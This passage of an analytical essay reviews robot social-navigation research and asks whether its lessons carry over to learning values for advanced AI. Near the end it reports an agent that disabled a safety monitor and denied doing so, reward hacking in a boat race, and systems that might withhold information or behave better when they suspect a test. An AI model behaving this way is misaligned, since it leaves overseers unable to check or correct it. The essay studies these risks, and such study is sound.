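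The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 25.3% of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 45.3% from written descriptions of the images but only 22.7% from the images themselves. Scores were lowest for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and higher for Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. An obvious explanation is that the models' training text covers some places less, although the questions for those places could also be harder. People from each country supplied the labels, and the benchmark kept only 39% of the candidate pairs, partly because it required majority agreement. Even locals therefore found many of the discarded pairs unclear.

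Yerukola and colleagues then trained a small model on 64,000 generated images with explanations based on web text about other norms. Its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. Scores in the weakest regions rose by 15 to 25 points, but the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. Some of the gain may come from learning when to answer "neutral", a skill that improved a great deal. Most of these norms concern gifts, meals, greetings and festivals, so the results are little direct evidence about behavior in corridors. They do suggest that a robot relying on such a model would be least reliable in the countries where robot data is also scarce.

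Text has one clear advantage over the unlabeled footage in the earlier example of two countries, because a sentence such as "people in Singapore keep left" includes the place where the convention applies. A robot that knows where it is can look up the convention, if someone has written it down correctly.

### Choosing among drawn paths

Roboticists use vision-language models in two main ways. Some have the model choose among paths that an ordinary planner has found, and others have it state the next action in words and give reasons for it.

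*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao et al., 2026) uses the first approach on a robot dog. A camera and a laser scanner locate people, and a program predicts where they will walk over the next 2.4 seconds. A planner then finds three to six distinct paths that avoid collisions, and the software numbers them and draws them on the camera image. The model describes each path in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason. While the model is running, a separate controller based on ORCA, the avoidance rule from simulated crowds, steers the robot and keeps it from hitting anyone.

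GPT-4o made good choices but took too long. Fang and colleagues therefore had it pick paths for 4,851 images from SCAND and trained a smaller model to imitate its picks. The images came from human demonstrators, but GPT-4o chose the paths, so whatever the small model learned about manners came mostly from text and hardly at all from the demonstrators' driving.

The researchers tested the robot three times in each of four staged scenes: a worker wiping a glass wall from a ladder, two people talking as they walked, a photographer with a subject, and a queue at a vending machine. The robot never entered the zones they had marked off around the ladder and between the people. Each of the five other systems failed in at least one scene. One of them, which looks for groups of people and goes around them, spent about eight seconds inside the ladder zone because the worker was alone.

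Twelve runs is a small sample, and the researchers chose the four norms themselves. Much of the success also came from the planner. In ten other scenes, 39% of its paths cut through a group when it ignored where people were heading, compared with 9% when it predicted their movement 2.4 seconds ahead. No reported comparison replaces the model with a random choice among the same paths, which would show how much the model added. The model probably mattered most for the ladder and the photograph, where the floor to be avoided is empty and nobody is about to walk on it.

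### The 54-person comparison

Before building the system, Fang and colleagues checked whether a model's choices resemble people's. Experts drew three or four feasible paths on each image in a set from SCAND. Fifty-four participants each picked the path they would take in daily life while respecting social norms, and the researchers gave the model each image 12 times. The model's two most frequent choices matched the main human choices in most images. People often split their votes among several paths, as expected when a scene has several acceptable answers.

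This standard is lenient. Two paths picked at random would include the most popular human choice half the time when there are four paths and two thirds of the time when there are three. If a match only requires sharing one of people's two favorites, random picks would match five times in six with four paths and every time with three. A model that understands the scenes would be expected to match in most images, but a model that understood nothing could come close to that. Comparing how often people and the model chose each path would be much more informative, as would reporting how often the model's single favorite was also people's favorite.

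The participants also chose paths they would take themselves, and a path that suits a person may not suit a robot dog. Someone who is late for a train may not take the path they said they would.

### Right reasons with the wrong motion

Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, took the second way, with a small model that discusses an image over several turns and then states the robot's next action. They had 265 images for training and 60 for testing. During reinforcement learning, the model earned more reward the closer its answer came in meaning to a reference answer. To measure this, a language network matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. Precision *P* is the average similarity for the model's words, recall *R* is the average for the reference's words, and the reward is

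2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The small trained model scored 0.51 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 0.25. GPT-4o's recall was 0.44, close to the trained model's 0.49, but its precision was only 0.08. Long answers that include the right action along with much else typically produce this pattern, so GPT-4o's low score may reflect wordiness more than poor social judgment. The measure could also give a good reward to an answer that steers the robot into a pedestrian, because "turn slightly left" and "turn slightly right" share two of their three words, and "left" and "right" occur in similar sentences.

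The small model's main advantage is speed. It produced 1.7 answers a second, compared with 0.2 for GPT-4o. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s would travel 0.7 m between the small model's answers and 5.7 m between GPT-4o's, by which point it would have passed the person it was avoiding.

A model can also reason well about people while misjudging where they are. Munje and colleagues compared models' answers with those of human respondents on scenes from SCAND. The table shows how often an answer matched that of a randomly chosen respondent. The rule-based program calculated its answers from the pedestrians' tracked positions. The best model overall was o4-mini.

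| | Where people are | How they move | How they respond to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| Average person | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| Rule-based program | 57% | 62% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 59% | 66% |

The model did slightly better than the average person on the social questions and slightly worse on the questions about position. The simple program beat it on all three kinds of question. GPT-4o's agreement on social questions rose from 35% to 47% when it could build on its own earlier answers about the scene, and Munje and colleagues found that better spatial information improved social answers too. These models are also from 2024 and 2025, but the comparison with the program is still useful, because a robot needs to know that someone is half a meter to its left before it can apply a rule about leaving room.

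Models rarely give the right reason for the wrong action when they answer test questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this on about 3% of the questions in Rezaei and colleagues' test. The problem appears when the model has to produce the movement itself. Fang and colleagues asked a model to draw a path on the image instead of choosing one, and it mostly drew a straight line to the goal, ignoring obstacles and people. They also ran an earlier system in which a model recommends one short movement at a time. The robot using that system stopped and turned in front of a pedestrian, and at the queue it kept turning right until it got stuck at an obstacle.

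Having a planner propose the paths avoids these failures, but the model can then choose nothing more considerate than the best path proposed. Fang and colleagues report that their software sometimes discards the ideal path before it reaches the model. The model also receives only the current image, so a queue that continues beyond the edge of the picture may look like two people standing around.

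### Three principles in a crossing game

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of stating a norm explicitly to a language model. In their computer game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing on fixed paths, and each player controls only speed. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets 50 more. In a collision, the pedestrian ends with −150 points and the vehicle with −100. The best joint score is 150, which the players reach when one yields without braking and the other crosses without accelerating.

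Ninety-six people played 3,456 games against one another in groups of three. Each game lasted about six seconds. Yang and colleagues sorted the games by joint score and looked for what distinguished the high-scoring ones. They found three principles, each with its own measure.

Outcome predictability means that it becomes clear early who will go first. A network trained on the games estimates the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision), and the uncertainty at any moment is

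*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

This is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Added up over time, it stayed below 5.27 in most good games. A game in which all three outcomes stayed equally likely would exceed that total after 3.3 seconds.

Yang and colleagues call the second principle "value alignment", by which they mean that the two players' attitudes complement each other, a narrower sense than Karnan's. They describe each player's attitude as an angle, arctan(*r*ₒ/*r*ₛ), where *r*ₛ reflects the player's own progress and *r*ₒ the other player's. A player pushing ahead has an angle near 0°, and one giving way has an angle near 90°. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°, for example 25° and 65°. If both players rush, the sum is much lower.

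Under the third principle, advantage awareness, the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first, and the vehicle can drive somewhat more assertively because a crash would harm it less.

Researchers inserted five language models into recorded games, giving them only the rules and the aim of maximizing their own score, and the models did badly. Three raised the risk of collision without crossing first more often, one crossed first more often by taking more risks, and one became too timid. So training on text did not reliably give these models the necessary tact, although the researchers had picked small, fast models and had not asked them about manners.

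Yang and colleagues then added the three principles to the instructions, along with running values for the uncertainty and the angles. Because language models are too slow for a six-second game, they trained small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new participants played 72 games each against these agents. The table gives approximate average scores, worked out from the published averages and percentage differences:

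| Who the person played against | Opponent's score | Person's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent given the three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Agent told to fear collisions above all | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Agent told to predict the other player first | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Another person | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |
| Agent given only the rules | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The agent with the three principles did best, and people did better against it than against each other. It earned less than they did, so it probably gave way more often than it went first. The instruction to fear collisions accounts for about 85% of the improvement over the agent with only the rules. The principles added another 12% to the joint score, which is worthwhile but much smaller than the nearly fourfold gain that Yang and colleagues emphasize. Their agent also received the extra measurements, so the words alone may account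 for less of the gain.

The team also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, without any language model, and entered them in a tournament against other programs. The agent rewarded only for the task had a fairly high individual score but a low joint score, and its estimated collision risk settled at about 15%. The agent also rewarded for following the principles had the highest individual and joint scores of all ten programs, with a collision risk of about 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that task reward alone doesn't produce socially compatible behavior.

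However, the task reward was the agent's own score, so an agent that did well at its partner's expense was doing what it was rewarded for. The second agent's reward also included the joint score and a doubled penalty for collision risk. Either change might have helped without the principles, and no version of the experiment separates the effects of the three. The result is good evidence that a reward should take the other person into account, but weaker evidence that it needs these particular principles.

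Networks trained to imitate recorded human players did not learn the three principles either, and they scored below the agent that had them. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because its training data contained no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

### What people write and what people do

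Yang and colleagues found their principles in recorded behavior, not in text, and then wrote them down, so their experiment shows the value of stating a norm once somebody has worked it out. Text written by the public would have differed on at least one point. Under the third principle, the vehicle should be bolder because a crash hurts it less. This fairly describes what the players did, but the usual road-safety advice is that drivers should take more care for the same reason.

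The two sources can disagree on pavements too. The advice in an etiquette guide may be to step aside before reading a message, while most people read as they walk. A robot that relied on the guide would predict that a phone user would stop, and might run into one who didn't. A robot trained only on footage might instead copy the phone users, as described earlier. People who write about norms may also be more annoyed by phones or queue-jumpers than everyone else.

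The sensible approach is to use footage to predict what other people will do, and to give more weight to what people say they expect when choosing what the robot does. At a crossing where pedestrians usually wait for cars, a driverless car would predict from recordings that a woman at the curb will stay there, but it would still stop for her because people say they expect cars to.

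## Whether the lessons carry over to values for advanced AI

Value learning means inferring what people want or hold right so that an AI can act on it. Johnson and Kuipers and Karnan both treat polite robots as a small version of this problem, though neither sets out the reasoning step by step. It needs four premises:

1. Good manners on a pavement and human values are both largely unstated, and a machine has to infer them mostly from what people do.
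2. The difficulties that roboticists have met come from this inference, not from robot hardware.
3. More data or a more capable learner doesn't remove them.
4. Navigation is the easier case, so what fails there will fail for values too.

If all four premises hold, anyone who plans to teach an advanced AI by showing it human behavior should expect the same trouble, and a corridor is an inexpensive place to study it. Each premise is only partly true, and the exceptions affect how much anyone can conclude from a robot's social navigation.

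### Walkers and raters

Large language models are the natural comparison, because developers train them mostly on human behavior. The first stage of training, predicting text that people have written, is imitation learning on a very large scale. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, called a reward model, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on it. The usual formula for the choices is

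P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward of an answer. This is the formula for choosing a side in a corridor, with answers in place of sides. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that IRL and RLHF rest on the same assumption, that people roughly maximize a reward and make random mistakes. They object that human mistakes are often systematic. People misjudge very high and very low probabilities, for example, and choose differently when someone words the same options differently.

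Social navigation and language model training both infer standards from people's choices, but language models start with better evidence. A ceiling camera records what walkers do for their own reasons, while a rater answers a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the question is usually whether an answer meets some standard, such as following the instructions or being harmless, rather than whether the rater would personally enjoy it. The rater's judgment is therefore much closer to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation than any tally of walkers' positions is. The builders of the wheelchair Vulcan had to assume that keeping right was a norm, whereas a developer can ask raters whether a reply is rude.

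### The same difficulties without wheels

If the difficulties come from inference, they should also appear in systems other than robots. Reward ambiguity does appear in models trained on human ratings. Suppose raters compare answers to medical questions, and in every pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. If 88% of them choose it, a reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for length can fit these choices with any weights that add up to about 2. For a new pair in which the shorter answer is the more accurate one, the model predicts that 88% of raters will choose the accurate answer if all the weight is on accuracy, 50% if the weight is split evenly, and 12% if it is all on length.

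Training on such a reward can make the error larger. Accuracy has a maximum but length doesn't, so under the evenly split reward, a language model that already answers correctly can still gain points by adding words. Real comparisons include some short, accurate answers, which would shift the weights toward accuracy. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reward models fitted to judgments in one context are unlikely to work well outside it.

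Raters also disagree, as demonstrators do. Developers normally pool raters' choices as if one person had made them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2024 proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose ten raters rank three responses to a request for a wedding toast: a toast that mocks a guest's accent, a plain toast, and a refusal. Seven rank them in that order. Three put the plain toast first, the refusal second and the mocking toast last. The mocking toast wins with 14 points, against 13 for the plain one and 3 for the refusal.

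If the developer adds a second plain toast that everyone ranks just below the first, the mocking toast gets 21 points and the first plain toast 23, so the winner changes although nobody has changed their mind. The result therefore depends partly on which alternatives the developer included. It also doesn't reflect how strongly the three raters object, just as a majority vote on passing distance wouldn't reflect how frightened some pedestrians are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people a harm affects most, or giving all the weight to the strongest objection when disagreement is serious. Either would probably rule out the mocking toast. The equivalent on a pavement would be to let people on crutches set the minimum distance.

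A robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always yield learns to keep going, because the simulation leaves out people who don't yield. A reward model also stands in for people, as does a rater who has one minute to check an answer that took an hour to produce, and both can have similar gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The program circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The paper compares such cases with a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. In one example, an auto repair shop paid its mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to mislead customers about what needed repairing.

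The economists' remedy is to deliberately weaken the measurable incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might need a lower reward for speed than engineers could easily give it, so that the much less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers still affects how it drives. The remedy is meant to prevent behavior like that of Guo and colleagues' pavement robot, which took more shortcuts over forbidden ground when its reward left out compliance.

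Language models can do more than exploit a gap. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had disabled a safety monitor and then denied it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The polite simulated pedestrians misled the robot, but it did nothing to change them, and nothing in the robot experiments corresponds to an agent interfering with the means of checking it and then giving a false account.

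Context causes trouble for language models too, as their uneven scores on norms from 16 countries showed. The same model serves people in all these countries, often without information about where they are, much like a robot trained on recordings that aren't labeled by country.

These parallels support the view that the four difficulties are caused by having to infer norms from behavior. But their severity depends a lot on engineering, as Han and colleagues' improved network and GPT-4o's slow choice of paths both showed. A robot's failure is therefore evidence about learning from people only after its builders have ruled out a poor or slow network as the cause.

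### Models that receive instructions

Language models don't have to infer norms from behavior alone. Users instruct and correct them, and developers write down principles for them, while pedestrians seldom tell a delivery robot anything. One example of such written principles is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so OpenAI now explicitly expects its models to handle the sort of rules this research is about.

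KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several of the new rules on inference from behavior. A model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what a user said from what it concluded. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions from someone with the same or greater authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. In another, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed.

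These rules supply assumptions about how people's choices relate to their wishes, which Armstrong and Mindermann found behavior can't supply. "A one-time request is not a lasting preference" is one such assumption, and OpenAI has written it down. A robot's builders could do the same, for instance by specifying that a person who steps aside for a robot has not shown a preference for walking near the wall.

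Written rules still leave a lot to infer, which OpenAI gives as a reason for revising its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it writes that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such gaps are unavoidable by comparing a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties almost certainly don't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Nobody can list every such case in advance, and listing more of them makes the contract more expensive to write. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract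 would have to define the right reward for every possible input and output.

Examples can help in cases that rules don't cover, but they can be as ambiguous as recorded walks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details may have this weakness. The agent should ask because fraud is likely, the payment is hard to reverse, and most users would want to know. An agent that had learned only one of these reasons would also ask. But the three reasons lead to different behavior when, say, a trusted supplier sends an unusually large bill. An example in which the reasons conflict would teach more, just as a robot learns more from meeting somebody on the unusual side of the corridor than from orderly traffic.

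Finally, a model has to learn to follow the text, which again takes training on examples and graded answers, with the problems those bring. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. OpenAI's models can presumably explain the Spec well, so the shortfall is probably in their behavior rather than their knowledge.

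Instructions and corrections therefore reduce how much of the standard a machine has to infer, much more so for a chatbot than for a robot among strangers. The machine still has to infer some of it, and that share will probably grow as developers give AI systems longer tasks with fewer instructions per decision.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for when ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be everything the data would show if R were the true reward, and let g(R) be what the user of the learned reward needs from it, such as the best route. The data are sufficient when, for any two rewards,

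f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, if the data can't distinguish two rewards, the difference between them must not matter to the application. In the hypothetical corridor where everybody met someone on their left, the rewards "keep right" and "keep clear of oncoming people" have the same f. They also have the same g if the robot will only meet people on its left. If it may also meet people on its right, they have a different g, and the data are insufficient no matter how many walkers the camera films.

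This supports the common reply that ambiguity is harmless unless it changes what a machine does. In many uses of AI, the ambiguity probably doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critical of learned rewards, accept them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving math homework, where people readily trade one aim against another. The reply is weaker for advanced AI because a more capable system has more options, and two rewards that match on everything a person could do may differ on something only the machine can do. A person padding an answer gets tired after a few pages, and a slow robot can't get far into a crowd before someone stops it, but a more capable system may not have these limits.

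Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. So however capable a learner is, and however long it studies the corridor footage, the footage alone would tell it only that the two weights add up to about 2. But a capable learner could also ask people, or arrange for someone to approach on the other side, and either would quickly settle the question. The premise therefore holds for more data of the same kind, but not for well-chosen data of another kind.

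Even well-chosen recordings would not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They connect it with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They write that IRL methods can't establish a reasonable human reward "no matter how powerful they become", so someone has to supply the assumptions.

A model trained on human writing could have absorbed many of those assumptions, though, and recent models already predict Americans' judgments of everyday behavior very well. But a model won't necessarily act on this knowledge. If developers train a system to win approval, it could use an excellent understanding of people to do so, whether or not it deserved the approval.

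Unlimited data would also leave disagreement unresolved, in a way that has little to do with machines. It would reveal exactly what each person prefers, but someone would still have to combine the preferences. The standard proposal is a weighted sum,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … ,

where each Uᵢ is one person's utility and each wᵢ is that person's weight. Suppose a robot that passes close to people makes faster deliveries. Seven residents gain 1 point each from this, and three who find it frightening lose 3 points each. With equal weights the total is 7 − 9 = −2, so the robot should keep its distance.

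But people's choices reveal only the product of how much they care and how consistently they choose. If the three residents are twice as consistent as the others, the same recordings imply that they lose only 1.5 points each. The total becomes 7 − 4.5 = +2.5, and the robot should pass close. Both versions fit the recordings equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing one person's gain with another's loss always needs a justification beyond preferences. Most people would probably say that the robot should keep its distance in either case, because being frightened on the way home is worse than getting dinner late. That moral judgment about which interests count for more doesn't come from the recordings.

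Varied, labeled data helps most with context, as the example of the two countries showed. Even there its help is limited, because people's preferences change, sometimes under the influence of the system that is learning them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who adapt their wishes to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that waited long enough would then find that people want what it has been giving them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining such manipulation as pushing a person toward situations in which that person chooses badly by their own standards. An observer would already need to know those standards to apply the definition.

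### Is walking the easier case?

Walking among people is harder than conversation in some ways. A robot has about a second to decide, while a chatbot can work for minutes. The robot usually can't ask people what they want, and every step it takes changes what they do next. Yang and colleagues found that telling a language model to work out the other player's intentions first did not significantly lower its risk of collision in recordings of their crossing game, although this helps in games where players take turns. A method that fails on a pavement because it is slow or can't ask questions can therefore still do well at helping somebody write a will.

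In other respects, walking norms are easier to learn than values. Nearly everyone agrees that pedestrians want to arrive without bumping into anyone. Mistakes show up within seconds and are seldom serious, and an experimenter can stage the same encounter a hundred times. A method that can't distinguish keeping right from keeping clear of others, even with these advantages, is unlikely to distinguish valuing honesty from liking the kind of thing honest people usually say. Failures caused by ambiguity or disagreement should carry over to values, but failures caused by the pace of walking should not.

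A more serious objection is that the norms of walking mostly settle coordination, where either side would do. The simulated walkers that Chen and colleagues trained developed a preferred passing side without any reward for one. Nobody loses by such a norm, so a machine only has to predict what others will do and fit in. Many values have to settle conflicts instead. Joining a queue is a small example, with payoffs like these:

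| | B waits in line | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits in line** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes in** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by pushing in whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B waits and 1 instead of 0 if B pushes in. But if both push in, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Johnson and Kuipers cite to explain why societies need norms. The norm they taught their wheelchair, keeping right, involves no such temptation. A learner that only predicts people and responds in its own interest will pass their test but still push into the queue. Their spectrum of norms, from driving on the right to moral principles about stealing, includes both types, but their experiment covers only one end of it.

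Some conflicts are harder than the queue because people disagree about the rule. Nearly everyone accepts that people should wait their turn, but people have argued for centuries about how much the rich owe the poor. No common pavement encounter involves that kind of disagreement. The closest case is probably how much inconvenience pedestrians should accept for the sake of delivery companies.

### Norms instead of preferences

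Several researchers think alignment should rely on norms, which is largely how people already handle such conflicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach preferentist and divide it into four theses: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, which a reward function can represent; rational agents maximize expected utility; an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. A robot that learns a reward from walkers by IRL and then maximizes it follows this approach closely.

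Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, borrowed from an earlier paper on AI accidents, shows what the approach can miss. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase of water is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid only for boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, that others would criticize her, and that she would feel ashamed.

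Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use three variations of the example to argue that a penalty for broken vases, or for disturbing anything, wouldn't be enough. In the first, the worker can't meet the deadline without knocking the vase over. In the second, the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, and nobody cares about vases. In the third, the patients also believe that breaking this particular vase will anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that writing a community's norms into an AI is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and that the AI needs to be able to work out, as the worker does, what the people around it would hold against it. They offer this as a conjecture and don't describe a system that can do it.

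Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. Their ideal general assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone prefers, or carry a preference from one context to another without good reason. It helps people with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It pays attention to the values behind a request, and it may refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, since raters judge answers by standards such as harmlessness. For delivery robots, the proposal would mean rules for using pavements that walkers, operators and the city had all accepted, in place of a weighted sum of everyone's wishes.

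*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behavior as normative when a widely conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. Sanctions can be as mild as a frown, and conventions are patterns that people reproduce because of precedent. The definition also covers norms that nobody can put into words, so it fits the norms of walking well. A learner using it might look at how people react when somebody breaks a pattern, such as the reactions Stanley Milgram's students got when they pushed into ticket queues.

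The norm-centered view seems to describe good conduct better than the preference-based view does, at least among strangers. A considerate walker doesn't add up everybody's utilities before joining a queue. The norm-centered view also replaces the weights in that sum with a negotiation, in which the three frightened residents could insist on a minimum distance. But a robot would still have to infer the norms from people's behavior. If people scowl at a robot that rolls through a queue, they may object to its cutting in, to its coming so close, or to robots generally, and the scowl alone doesn't show which. A system learning norms would therefore face the same kind of ambiguity as one learning rewards.

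The view also needs a way to deal with bad norms. People enforce many rules that they should not, and if sanctions define what is normative, a machine that learns from them will learn those rules too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, which is one reason they want standards that people would agree to, not merely standards that people enforce. If hardly anyone privately wants a rule, that is a good reason to drop it, but a machine that looked only at sanctions would not detect this. A sensible system would probably use norms to decide how to act today, and use evidence about people's wishes and welfare to identify norms to reconsider.

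Negotiation among everyone with a stake is still a long way off. OpenAI writes the Model Spec itself, although Constantin reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with it. OpenAI decides first and consults afterward, like the operator who picks a robot's passing distance.

### What a corridor can't show

The robot experiments all lack three features of advanced AI that are among the main reasons people worry about it.

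The first is a learner more capable than its teachers. Ordinary people walk among pedestrians better than current robots do, so they can watch a robot and see what it did wrong. People can't check a more capable system so easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once a machine's reward differs from what people want, the two sides are in a strategic game. An advanced system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. A robot on a pavement has little to withhold, because anyone can see where it went. Researchers could partly simulate this gap by giving raters less information than the robot has, for example by showing them only half of each scene, and then measuring whether the robot behaves worse in the half the raters can't see.

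A second problem is that the learner may recognize a test. Vulcan's software could not represent that it was in a study, but language models can notice signs of a test in the text they receive. Mowshowitz quotes a new rule at the highest level of OpenAI's Spec that requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and thinks it should cover all effects. The rule would be unnecessary if models never concluded that they were in such a setting. If a system behaves better because it suspects a test, passing many tests does not show how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one.

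The third is slow or irreversible harm. Johnson and Kuipers chose interactions that last seconds to minutes, which excludes anything that takes months. Even on pavements some effects may be slow. Older people might gradually stop using a street where robots crowd them, and a 90-minute trial would record only those who still came. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that optimizing a social network's feed for clicks may damage people's engagement with it in the long run. Running a robot in one retirement home for a year, with a second home for comparison, would reveal some of the slow effects. However, a trial that revealed irreversible harm would already have caused it.

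### What a pass or a failure is worth

These gaps suggest that failure on the small test is informative while success is not. A calculation shows when this is right. Suppose that one proposed method in ten is sound, meaning good enough for teaching values to an advanced AI, and that researchers try a method on robots first. Three sets of invented numbers give these results:

| | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a failure |
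|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Test that also depends on speed | 65% | 60% | 11% | 9% |
| Demanding test | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |

Of every 1,000 methods given the easy test, 95 are sound and pass, 540 are unsound and pass, 5 are sound and fail, and 360 are unsound and fail. A pass therefore raises the chance that a method is sound from 10% to only 15%, while a failure lowers it to 1.4%, so the claim is correct for this test. Vulcan's test of keeping right was probably easy, since counting positions was enough to pass it.

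In the second row, robots often fail because they are slow, and this happens to sound methods nearly as often as to unsound ones. Researchers then learn little from either a pass or a failure, so failure is informative only if navigation is easier in the relevant respects. In the third row, a pass more than triples the chance that the method is sound, so success can be informative if poor methods seldom pass the test. Such a test might include people approaching on the unusual side, a queue that blocks the only route, a tempting shortcut, and raters who see only part of the scene.

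However, there is a limit to how demanding a corridor test can be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 methods are sound, and that half of the 900 unsound ones would break down only with a learner that deceives its teachers, recognizes tests or does harm slowly. In a corridor, these 450 methods would behave like sound ones and pass at the same 95% rate. Even if the test caught every other unsound method, about 428 unsound methods would pass along with 95 sound ones. A method that passed would then have at most an 18% chance of being sound, and more encounters or better raters would not raise that limit.
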